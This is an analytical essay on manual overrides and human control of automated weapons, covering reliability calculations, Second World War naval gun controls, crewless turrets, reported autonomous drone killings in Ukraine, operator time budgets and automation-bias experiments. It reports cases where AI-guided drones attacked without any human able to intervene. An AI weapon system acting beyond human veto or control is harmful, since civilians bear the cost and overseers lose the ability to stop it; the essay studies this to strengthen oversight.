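The one-tenth share is an assumption, and the true figure will vary from weapon to weapon. It could be large even where the two paths share no parts at all, because both may struggle in the same conditions. Suppose that fog or heavy spray affects one demand in ten. In those conditions the automation fails 11% of the time and the manual path 55%. On the remaining demands the figures are 1% and 5%. Each path's overall rate is unchanged, at 2% and 10%. But both now fail on 0.65% of demands, more than three times the independent figure:

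(0.1 × 0.11 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0065

Two paths with separate wiring and power can still both fail in fog. This is a good argument for the fuze board's rule that two features must sense different things. A radar and an optical sight will tend to fail in different weather, while two cameras looking through the same spray will probably fail together.

A more basic problem with the calculation is the source of the 2%. If the automation is mostly software, MIL-STD-882E gives analysts little reason to trust any such figure. Without evidence, an analyst could cautiously assume that the software always fails when it matters, which makes the pair only as reliable as the manual path, with a failure rate of 10%. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a switch fails from records of other relays and switches, so a manual path made of such parts gives them at least one figure they can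 defend, though the operator's error rate remains hard to estimate.

### The same two paths can make accidental firing more or less likely

The discussion so far covers only a weapon's failure to engage when it should. A second path also affects how often the weapon fires when nobody wants it to, and that effect depends on how engineers connect the paths to the gun.

Suppose each channel has a one in a million chance per hour of producing a false firing signal. If either channel can fire the gun, the risk doubles to about two in a million per hour. If both must agree before the gun fires, and the channels are independent, the chances multiply and the risk falls to about one in a trillion per hour.

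Requiring both channels to agree means the gun fails to fire whenever either one fails. With the earlier figures, both work on 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of demands, so the gun fails to fire on 11.8%.

| Connection to the gun | Fails to fire when needed | Fires when nobody wants it to, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 2% | 1 in a million |
| Either channel can fire | 0.2% | 2 in a million |
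| Both channels must agree | 11.8% | 1 in a trillion |

The same two channels, built from the same parts, can make the gun ten times less likely to fail when needed or about six times more likely. Both designs add a manual channel, but the wiring determines whether it helps and with which problem.

These risks also build up over a weapon's life. MIL-STD-882E's lowest probability level for a hazard that still exists is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Over 10,000 hours of operation, a single channel with a risk of one in a million per hour has about a 1% chance of firing by accident. With two such channels, the chance is about 2% if either can fire, but one in 100 million if both must agree, which is well below the threshold.

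But that last figure holds only if the two channels share almost no false signals. If a shared cable or a burst of interference caused just 1% of one channel's false signals to appear on the other as well, the risk would be about one in 100 million per hour. Over 10,000 hours that is one in 10,000, which is far above the threshold, and almost all of it comes from the shared signals.

The one-in-a-trillion figure is the chance that both false signals arise within the same hour. The risk is higher if a false signal can stay on, without yet firing the gun, until somebody inspects the channel. If inspections happen every 1,000 hours, each channel has a one in a thousand chance of developing a false signal between inspections. The chance that both do is one in a million per interval, or an average of one in a billion per hour, which is a thousand times higher. The M197's paired chips avoid much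 of this problem because the panel checks for disagreement between them whenever it has power.

One way to avoid the worse figure in either column is to require two independent signals within each channel, such as an order to arm and an order to fire, and then let either channel fire the gun. If the two signals are independent, each channel's risk of unwanted firing is about one in a trillion per hour, and having two channels doubles that risk, which hardly matters. The extra parts will sometimes fail, so each channel is a little less likely to work when needed.

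If the manual path is needed only to veto firing, a switch that can interrupt the firing circuit but can't complete it is enough. This switch is easier to justify than a full set of manual controls with hand cranks and a local trigger because it doesn't add a risk of accidental firing.

### Hazards that a manual path brings with it

Even a well-wired second path creates hazards that these calculations leave out. One is a sneak path, an unintended route by which current from one circuit reaches another, perhaps through a shared connector or a damaged wire. The more circuits lead to the trigger, the more sneak paths there can be. The munitions rules that Hughes describes therefore require designers to keep safety features physically and functionally apart when all of them use logic devices, and recommend a separate power supply for the safety logic. The M197's control panel checks its connections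 for short circuits to ground, to power and to each other.

With two sets of controls, a person can also be wrong about which one is active. A sailor might grab the joystick while the selector is still set to automatic, and lose several seconds working out why the gun doesn't respond. The opposite mistake could be worse, because the crew would believe the automation was guarding the ship when the gun would fire only on a manual command. As with a hold-fire order, the display should show the selector's actual position as well as the last order given.

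A manual path that bypasses the computer also increases the risk of unauthorised use. Software can check who is giving an order, whereas a direct firing circuit will normally work for anyone who can reach it. Designers can put the circuit behind a lock or a guarded door, but the crew may need it within seconds, and they cannot use it if the person with the key is elsewhere.

The most common danger is that the manual backup has failed without anyone noticing. A crew that uses the automation every day will notice when it breaks, but a rarely used manual control can stay broken for months. Suppose it develops a hidden fault about once every 5,000 hours. If the crew tests it every 1,000 hours and repairs any faults, it will be out of order about 9% of the time. Testing only every 5,000 hours raises that to about 37%, not counting mistakes by an operator who has had no practice.

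Frequent testing of a weapon carries its own risks, because a full test operates the parts that keep the weapon safe. For fuzes, Janow's board prefers built-in tests that check only circuit continuity, and it doesn't support exercising the safety features during them. A continuity check will detect a severed cable in the manual path, but not whether the motors still respond to the joystick or whether anyone aboard can still hit a target with it. To test those, the crew has to practise with the real controls while a separate interlock keeps the gun from firing.

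## Why designers keep a manual path and why they remove it

Practising with manual controls takes time that a crew could spend on something else, and the crew may never need the skill. Navies accepted the lost time because they expected enemy shells to hit the fire-control system along with the rest of the ship.

The U.S. Navy's 5-inch gun of the Second World War could still fire without most of its fire-control system. Normally a director, a station high on the ship that tracked the target, aimed the guns by electrical signals. The United States Naval Academy's 1957 textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* covers the alternatives in its chapter *Semiautomatic Weapons*. Inside the mount, a sailor called the pointer controlled its elevation and another called the trainer controlled its bearing. Each had a lever with four settings.

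| Setting | What moves the gun | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Signals from the director control the hydraulic drive | The director, its cables, the drive and electric power |
| Local | A handwheel controls the drive through a servo, which turns small movements into commands | The servo, the drive and electric power |
| Hand | The handwheel controls the drive without the servo | The drive and electric power |
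| Manual | Gears connect the handwheel directly to the mount | The gears and the sailor |

The labels are easy to misread because "hand" control still needed electricity, and only "manual" control worked without it. The two levers worked separately, so a crew that lost the elevation drive could raise the barrel manually and still turn the mount under power.

Cranking the twin mount by hand was slow. Its motor had 40 horsepower, and a person at a crank can sustain perhaps a tenth of one horsepower. According to the textbook, crews normally used only the low-speed gear in manual operation. That speed could be enough to hit a ship or a bunker, but probably not an aircraft crossing overhead.

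The gun could fire electrically, but it also had a mechanical firing path. The pointer could press a foot treadle that released the firing pin through rods and levers. The Navy cut a cam to a separate pattern for each mount, and this cam blocked both methods whenever the barrel pointed at the ship's own structure. The crew could fall back on the treadle without giving up that interlock.

Without the computer, the crew first lost the correct sight settings, which it had displayed on dials in the mount. They still had telescopes but had to judge range and lead some other way. The Navy provided some intermediate steps, so a broken rangefinding circuit didn't necessarily require going straight to the handwheels. *FCS Mark37*, a manual for the system that directed these guns, lists optical ranging and manual tracking with radar among its alternate methods, along with local control.

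Crews rehearsed these failures. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Johnston I*, a history of the destroyer USS Johnston, records a drill in February 1944 on "damage control and fire control casualties", where "casualties" means equipment damage and breakdowns. That October, in the battle off Samar, Japanese shells cut the power to three of the ship's five 5-inch guns.

Tanks keep a simpler manual backup. The gunner of an American M1 Abrams sits in the turret beside the gun, with hand cranks to turn the turret and raise the barrel, and an auxiliary telescope in case the main sight fails. This backup covers a failed sensor as well as a failed motor, because the telescope doesn't need the laser rangefinder or the ballistic computer.

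Designers also keep a manual path for routine maintenance. A technician must be able to move a gun when there is no target and the rest of the system is switched off. *MK 75 Gun Mount Control System*, a text on a later naval gun, gives maintenance and testing as the purpose of the local control switches.

People can also shoot at, or spare, things that the system's designers never thought of. On 19 February 1944 the Johnston was shelling bunkers on Parry Island in the Pacific when its crew noticed a wrecked Japanese aeroplane on the beach. They fired at it for about a quarter of an hour because it was a good place to hide machine guns. A programmed list of target types would hardly have included "wrecked aeroplane that might conceal a machine gun". The list would also be useless if the rules changed, for example because a truce had begun an hour earlier.

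### What a crewless turret gives up

The handwheels on the 5-inch gun were not the only reason to have people in the mount, because sailors were already there to load every round by hand, at about 15 a minute for an experienced crew. Once machinery loads the gun and a camera replaces the telescope, the only remaining reason to put people beside the gun may be to operate the backups. In a tank, that means putting them in the turret, the part most exposed to enemy fire.

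The three crew members of the Russian T-14 tank sit in an armoured compartment in the hull, and nobody sits in the turret with the gun and its automatic loader. A hit on the turret might wreck the gun but leave all three alive. The turret can also be smaller, which saves weight. Steel armour 50 millimetres thick weighs about 390 kilograms per square metre, so using eight square metres less saves about three tonnes.

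The Navy's four settings help show what the crew of any such vehicle loses by moving into the hull. Automatic control still works from there, and so does a version of local control, because an electrical signal can travel from a joystick in the hull as easily as from one beside the gun. Direct mechanical control is much harder, because the crew would need a shaft or a hydraulic line that reaches the turret machinery through a rotating joint. A plain telescope has the same difficulty, since its light has to pass through that joint too. A brochure could fairly use "backup control" to describe either such a connection or just a second set of electronics, so each vehicle has to be checked individually.

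If the backup is electronic, the crew can still aim after losing one camera or one computer, but not after losing electrical power to the turret. If the loader jams, a crew member has to climb out to reach it. In all these cases the crew can still veto firing and switch the gun off, but it cannot take over control in the worst failures.

The manual path in a crewed turret is most useful in minor failures, such as a flat battery or a blown fuse. A hit hard enough to wreck the drives may also kill the gunner who would have turned the crank, which is a common-cause failure. Minor failures are common enough to matter, but a designer can also protect against them with a second battery, which doesn't require a crewed turret.

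A remote weapon station is a gun on a powered mount outside a vehicle, which a gunner aims from inside with a screen and a joystick. Some stations also let the gunner open a hatch, stand up behind the gun and fire it by hand. This manual path works without the screen, joystick or motors, but it puts the gunner's head and shoulders outside the armour, and armies buy these stations to avoid that exposure. If the remote controls fail under fire, a commander might reasonably drive away rather than expose the gunner, so the backup is mostly usable when the vehicle is not being attacked.

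Staffing is another reason to remove manual control. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* describes ALITA, an air-defence battery that the Ukrainian company Aero Center is developing against attack drones. It is to have 64 interceptor drones that take off automatically when a threat appears and fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour, with two people running all of them. The company expects this to cut personnel by 70 to 80%. Two people can't fly 64 fast interceptors by hand, and training a pilot for each one would cancel the saving. The design therefore drops manual takeover for reasons of cost and speed, but it still requires an operator's consent, given as the final command to attack, so the weapon isn't free to choose what it attacks.

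### When the manual path is a radio link

Every override on a drone has to travel over a link, usually by radio, which makes the override a weakness. A drone that waits for consent can't attack while an enemy is jamming the link. An enemy who learns to imitate the operator's signals could order the drone home or, if the link allows takeover, fly it. If the drone sends back video, that signal can also reveal its location. Strong authentication makes false orders much harder to send, but it doesn't prevent jamming or stop an enemy from detecting the drone's transmissions.

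According to Outlook India (2026), a drone can navigate through jamming without an operator's help and still need one to select and approve the target. Both sides in Ukraine already widely use drones that let an operator pick the target on the video, then lock on and steer the last stretch alone. If jamming begins 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the operator has to choose the target at least 25 seconds before impact. The drone still attacks a target that a person selected, and jamming only removes the operator's ability to call off the attack during those 25 seconds.

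This fails when jamming starts so far from the target that the operator can't yet see it on the screen. The operator then has nothing to approve before the link is lost, and the designer has to decide whether the drone should abort or select a target without approval. In two cases that became public in 2026, drones appear to have selected targets without approval.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed people for the first time. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of Aero Center, who spoke to journalists at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy in London. He described a single test about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

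According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report on the New Scientist article, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres toward the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a set area and attacked what their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Kokhanovskyy said everything the drones found in that area would be destroyed.

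Afterwards the unit used piloted drones to inspect the area and found several dead soldiers and one destroyed truck. People inferred that the ten quadcopters were responsible. This is plausible, but other weapons also kill people near an active front, and the bodies and wreckage don't establish what each quadcopter attacked or whether any of them attacked the wrong target.

The rest of the evidence is also thin. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), a Polish analysis, notes that Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, that no recording of the attacks exists, and that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries didn't answer questions about it. RBC-Ukraine adds that Aero Center had no connection with the test. The public account therefore comes from one man in the drone industry who neither took part in the test nor watched it. He may well be right, and he seems to have had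 little reason to invent a test of somebody else's drones, though publicity for autonomy could help his business.

Later retellings have dropped some of these qualifications. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz states as fact that the machines killed at least two combatants.

If the account is accurate, the people who launched the drones gave up consent, veto, takeover and deactivation together, no later than about ten minutes into the flight, and relied on the area restriction instead. Target type seems to have limited the drones little, since OKO.press gives the categories as people, buildings and vehicles, which cover nearly everything on a battlefield. None of these reports mentions a timer. This setup is defensible only if the launching unit is sure that nobody in the area is a civilian, a medic, a prisoner or one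 of its own soldiers, and that nobody will become one in the next few minutes.

Ukraine did not adopt the method. Its defence ministry bars full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a drone unit that had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. The rule may be loosening. Kokhanovskyy said officials and defence companies were discussing relaxing it, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

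### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. On 24 August The New York Times reported that an experimental artificial intelligence system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the investigation, attributes the finding to Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this and other strikes. Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting.

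The investigators say the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts say it included terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

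They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left it to pick the exact target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks.

The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could stop or steer the drone. An operator can also fly a drone through a trailing optical fibre, which needs no antenna, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions investigators finding a fibre. The evidence that the drone chose its own target is weaker. A drone that simply flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, so this claim depends on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined and described to the newspaper.

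Outsiders have confirmed only part of what has been reported. Nvidia agreed that the newspaper's photographs showed its Jetson Orin computer, but that doesn't establish what the computer was doing. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones containing these modules, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. People chose the petrol station, however, and Bondar has also cautioned, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, that this kind of technology isn't autonomous at every stage of an operation.

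An override might not have saved anyone, because it prevents harm only if the operator wants to prevent it. If the account is right, the deaths resulted more from a navigation error than from the choice of target. An operator with video and the ability to take over might have flown around the building, but would then have hit the planned target, a petrol station in a city. An operator who had seen people sheltering there might have called off the attack, or might not have cared.

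### Limits set before launch

A person who can't intervene later can still set limits beforehand. The designs described so far differ in what they removed and what they replaced it with.

| Design | What the person can no longer do | What remains or replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote weapon station | Take over by hand without leaving the armour | Screen and joystick, with veto and deactivation |
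| Crewless turret | Move the gun without electrical power, unless it has a mechanical link | Backup electronics, with veto and deactivation |
| ALITA interceptors, as planned | Fly each drone by hand | Consent to each attack |
| Drone that locks on after an operator's choice | Veto the attack once the link has gone | Consent to a particular target |
| Drones near Bakhmut, as described | Anything, once they were searching | A set area |
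| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, as described | Anything after launch | A chosen destination and a trained target type |

A limit can cover area, duration or target type, and each depends on something different. A limit on area is meant to replace the radio link, but it works only if the drone knows where it is. Drones normally get their position from satellite navigation, which an enemy who jams the control link will probably jam as well. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence thinks that Russia's V2U attack drone compares its camera view with stored terrain images for this reason. If the comparison goes wrong, the drone may search outside its permitted area without registering an error.

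A limit on target type depends on the recognition software. If the software misidentifies a water tank as a propane tank, the rule "attack only propane tanks" won't prevent the drone from attacking it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the related point that a model learns what a category looks like without being trained on the actual object it will attack. He writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim".

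A limit on duration needs only a clock, so it is the hardest of the three to disrupt. A self-deactivation timer would switch off the drone's ability to attack after a set number of minutes, regardless of the state of its camera or navigation. It could also make the warhead safe if the drone came down without exploding. Ukrainian officials say that some of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. But a timer alone would still leave a large area exposed. In another ten minutes, a drone flying at the speed of the quadcopters near Bakhmut could reach anything within three to five kilometres, an area of roughly 30 to 80 square kilometres. A timer and a boundary together would restrict the drone much more than either would alone.

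No limit set before launch can adjust to what happens afterward. During a ten-minute flight, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 8 kilometres, so an area that was empty at launch can easily have people in it when the drone arrives. If people enter the area at random, one an hour on average, the chance that somebody arrives within t hours of launch is 1 − e^(−t), or about 3% for two minutes, 15% for ten and 39% for thirty. A shorter flight greatly reduces this chance but never brings it to zero. A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may also have surrendered since then, without having moved.

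Castellanos-Jankiewicz's conclusion that human control is "reduced to an illusion" in jammed missions seems about right for a drone that searches several square kilometres for half an hour. It goes too far for a two-minute flight over a small area that somebody checked a minute before launch, because that person has already decided most of what will happen.

In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, Ayeza Areej asks for both limits on where and when a weapon may operate and reliable ways to intervene and deactivate it. Areej is writing about weapons that go on learning in use, but the combination makes sense for simpler ones too. The usual objection, that jamming makes the second requirement useless, is much weaker than it looks.

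Suppose jamming blocks the radio link on 60 of 100 missions. A drone that needs consent over that link fails on those 60. A drone with no receiver attacks on all 100, and nobody can recall it. If the second drone had a small receiver for stop orders and continued when it received none, it could still attack on all 100, but a person could call it off on 40 of them. Jamming is therefore a serious reason not to make an attack depend on a radio message, but it doesn't justify leaving out a veto that the attack can proceed without.

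A receiver also transmits nothing, so it doesn't reveal the drone. Without video, the operator couldn't correct a mistake visible only through the drone's camera. But many reasons to stop the attack come from other sources, such as a report that friendly troops have moved forward or that a ceasefire has begun. An enemy who faked the stop order would stop the attack but couldn't use the order to redirect it.

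The drone could instead abort when it receives no signal, which is safer for anyone in the area, but an army at war is unlikely to accept a weapon that a jammer can stop. If the drone continues, the people who launch it have to set the area and the timer on the assumption that the veto won't work, because a drone that sends nothing back can't confirm that it has received the order.

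## Whether an operator can override in time

A stop order sent after the shot is useless, even if it reaches the weapon. Whether an operator can act soon enough depends on the time budget, which is the time from detection to the last useful moment to act, minus the time it takes to form a track, notice the target, judge it and press the control. If the budget is negative, the operator can't override that engagement.

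### Working out the time budget

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile at 10 kilometres and the ship has to engage it before it comes within 1 kilometre. The missile covers those 9 kilometres in 30 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 10 seconds at 900. Suppose also that the system needs 4 seconds to form a track and the operator needs 8 seconds to notice a target, judge it and press the button. These are round figures for illustration.

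If a missile is flying at 300 metres per second, 26 seconds remain once the system has a track, so the operator can judge three such missiles one after another. At 900 metres per second, only 6 seconds remain, which isn't enough to judge one. The same calculation gives very different results for slower aircraft.

| Target | Speed (m/s) | Time from 10 km to 1 km | Left once there is a track | Judgements that fit |
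|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 70 | 129 s | 125 s | 15 |
| Airliner | 250 | 36 s | 32 s | 4 |
| Slower missile | 300 | 30 s | 26 s | 3 |
| Faster missile | 900 | 10 s | 6 s | 0 |

On these assumptions, the operator does not have time to judge a target flying faster than 750 metres per second, but there is seldom a reason to spare a fast missile heading for the ship. A veto is most needed for helicopters and airliners, which fly slowly enough to allow one if the operator isn't busy with another task.

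If a salvo of four missiles appears all at once, travelling at 300 metres per second, the operator finishes judging the fourth 36 seconds after detection, which is 6 seconds too late. In semi-automatic mode, nobody approves the fourth shot in time, and the missile gets through. In automatic mode, the gun fires at the fourth target without anyone having checked it.

Spreading the missiles out helps the operator for a while. If one appears every 5 seconds and each takes 8 seconds to judge, the operator falls 3 seconds further behind with each one. The operator judges the first seven in time but is 3 seconds late on the eighth. From then on, the operator can judge at most five of every eight missiles.

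A veto also has an earlier deadline than consent. An operator who has to approve a shot can do so until the target reaches 1 kilometre, but a veto has to come before the gun fires, and an automatic gun may fire much sooner. Suppose it opens fire at 5 kilometres. A contact flying at 300 metres per second reaches that range in under 17 seconds. After the 4 seconds for the track, the operator has time to judge one target instead of three. If the gun fires as soon as it has a track, the operator has no time to judge the target, even if the panel has a veto button. Designers could delay firing, but the ship would then have less time for a second attempt if the first one missed.

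### Vetoing, switching off and taking over

The 8 seconds assumed above are for a veto or consent. To veto one engagement, the operator only needs to know enough about that contact to rule it out, for example that it is the airliner that left the nearby airport ten minutes ago.

Switching the weapon off can be quicker than judging each target, because the operator only has to conclude that the weapon is behaving wrongly, and one press covers the whole salvo. But it leaves the ship without that weapon and may not stop an engagement already under way.

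Takeover takes the longest. The operator has to work out where the target is, where the gun is pointing, which controls are active and how far ahead of the target to aim, all while these things are changing. Suppose each judgement takes 8 seconds, and finding the target in a sight and laying the gun on it adds another 10. In 26 seconds, the operator could then take on one target instead of three, not counting the time needed to hit it.

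*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a U.S. Army primer on automated air defence, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situational awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. This definition helps explain the difference between vetoing a shot and aiming the gun. An operator can often veto with only the first two. Aiming at a moving target also requires the third, because shells aimed using a picture that is five seconds old will land in the wrong place.

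Automation makes it harder for operators to keep their picture of the situation up to date. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that people replaced by an automatic controller are slower to notice when something goes wrong and then take longer to get back into the task. The delay before a takeover is therefore likely to be longest on the most automated weapons.

### Supervising a weapon that seldom needs help

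Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The person sets the goals and watches while a computer runs the process from moment to moment. Hawley and colleagues argue that this is a different job from the old one, not just an easier version of it, and that air-defence organisations did not understand it well.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Operators usually remain responsible for abnormal conditions. Hawley and colleagues summarise her objection to this arrangement: engineers install an automatic controller because it should do the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check its work. The person can do this only by knowing what correct behaviour looks like, and if engineers could specify that completely, a computer could act on it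 faster and more reliably. A human supervisor therefore adds most when the situation is ambiguous, but ambiguous targets also take the longest to judge, so 8 seconds is probably too short for them.

Watching is also tiring. Even highly motivated people find it hard to keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, and a watch on a warship lasts for hours. Some designers ask operators to keep a log, but Hawley and colleagues point out that people can write entries without thinking about what they mean. If inattention makes the operator take 10 seconds longer to notice the first missile, there is time for only two of the three judgements otherwise possible at 300 metres per second.

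Good automation can delay an override by hiding a developing fault. An automatic controller may compensate for the fault so well that the readings stay normal until it can compensate no further. The operator learns of the fault only then, when there is least time to deal with it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems signal unambiguously when they are drifting towards failure.

Skills also fade without practice. Pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls lose proficiency in flying by hand, and crews who seldom need to coordinate can lose that ability. This most obviously affects takeover, since an operator can't learn to aim a gun during an attack. A veto requires almost no manual skill, but the operator must still be able to identify targets, and may lose that ability if the computer always identifies them first.

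A lack of manual skill may not show in an automated system's early years, because its first operators learned on manual equipment. Bainbridge warned that such systems may depend on these operators' skills, and wondered where their successors would learn them. Simulators can replace some of the lost practice, but they are weakest on extreme situations, because instructors can't simulate unknown faults.

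### When operators accept a wrong answer

An operator who is awake, skilled and has time to override may still agree with the machine when it is wrong. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows an incorrect instruction.

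Agreeing with a reliable system is usually sensible, which is why the bias is hard to train away. Suppose a system misidentifies one target in 1,000, and an operator would catch 90% of its mistakes but also wrongly reject 2% of its correct answers. Over 1,000 targets, the operator would veto about 20 correct answers and at most one mistake, so around 95% of the vetoes would be errors. An operator who gets accurate feedback on these will learn to veto less, and will then be less likely to veto when the system is wrong. Hawley and colleagues cite a consistent finding from an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, in which failures did more harm when the automation was more reliable.

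*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a task in which participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants didn't know that the robot's opinion was random.

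When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in a first experiment with 135 people and 67.3% in a second with 423. After a disagreement, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Participants had no time limit on their first answer, so haste doesn't explain these results.

These figures overstate how irrational people were. If two equally accurate observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right, so a participant who thought the robot was as accurate as they were would have had no reason to prefer either answer. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong, but they got no feedback on whether their answers or the robot's were correct. The participants were also not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues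 stress that the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. Still, the experiments show that people who are unsure can stop acting as a check on a machine, even with lives supposedly at stake. Participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been noticeably more confident in it beforehand.

Trained people may be less likely to follow an algorithm's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail, then received advice and could change the answer. In the rounds that participants could solve by looking carefully, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in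 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for other differences.

The gap between the West Point cadets and the civilians may not be due to military training, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets knew more about artificial intelligence and had scored 77% in practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52%, about what guessing would give. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the survey three years before the cadets.

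Some apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice in general. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, and nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar match among 62 other U.S. cadets, who spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser. When the adviser then recommended a different answer to a moral dilemma, about 48% changed their judgement, whichever kind of adviser they had. Replacing the computer's recommendation with a colleague's might therefore not make the operator more critical.

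Two smaller experiments tested how timing affects people's use of AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI-assisted pathology with 28 participants, the average score for reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people had to identify objects from a simulated drone within 2.5 seconds while a coloured marker showed an AI's opinion. Participants were right 50.2% of the time when a wrong marker appeared at once and 61.1% when it was delayed. With correct markers, the figures were 87.1% and 90.3%. The delay may have let people form their own view first, but the fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of reliability.

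Baker and colleagues also combined individual answers into simulated teams. With the instant false marker, teams of eight were right only about 74% of the time. The team members never worked together, so the result is weak evidence about real crews, but it suggests that adding operators who see the same false label is a poor substitute for an independent source of information.

All of these experiments concern errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. They apply most directly to semi-automatic mode, where a wrong recommendation needs a person's approval to do harm. In automatic mode the operator errs by omission, doing nothing while the weapon engages the wrong target, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say their design couldn't test such errors. A veto could fail much more often than these percentages suggest, because the operator has to interrupt something already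 happening instead of answering a question.

### Who gets the blame

An override that nobody could use in time may still be useful to the people who built or ordered the weapon, because after an accident they can say that the operator could have stopped it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

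An operator may not have time to override a fast weapon. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) discuss weapons so fast that the time for a human response approaches zero. They work for a contractor that studies how people use military systems, and they write that the fighters and commanders who employ such systems will ultimately be responsible for what the systems do. That is fair to a commander who had time to think before choosing automatic mode, but not to a sailor who needed 8 seconds to respond and had 6.

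A weapon this fast should still have a veto button, because the button that is useless against the 900-metre-per-second missile would give the operator ample time to spare a helicopter. But nobody should count the veto as human control when the time budget is negative. The specification could state the target speed and the number of simultaneous targets beyond which the designers don't expect a veto to work. The weapon could also record when it formed the track, when the display showed it and when it fired. Investigators could then work out how long the operator had, and if that was too short, they should look at whoever chose the mode.

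### Giving the operator more time

The most direct remedy is a slower mode. In the example, the weapon could wait for consent on anything below 750 metres per second and fire automatically only at faster targets. An operator would then judge every airliner and helicopter, provided the system measured its speed correctly. However, the fourth missile in a slow salvo would get through unless the crew changed mode in time. Detecting targets at 20 kilometres instead of 10 would also help, but the operator could still judge only two of the 900-metre-per-second missiles, up from none. A longer-range radar would not help against a missile that stays below the horizon.

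The evidence for slowing down is indirect. The pathology experiment suggests that people rely less on advice when they have more time, but it did not involve weapons or compare firing modes.

Crews can also make some decisions earlier. If they have already marked one of four contacts as friendly, they have time to decide on the other three within the 26 seconds. But an early decision can be out of date, for example if an airliner is running late or has left its usual route. Cowen and Williams would by default have operators approve actions instead of intervening only when something looks wrong, which should keep them engaged. They make an exception for cases where there is almost no time, which is when overriding is hardest.

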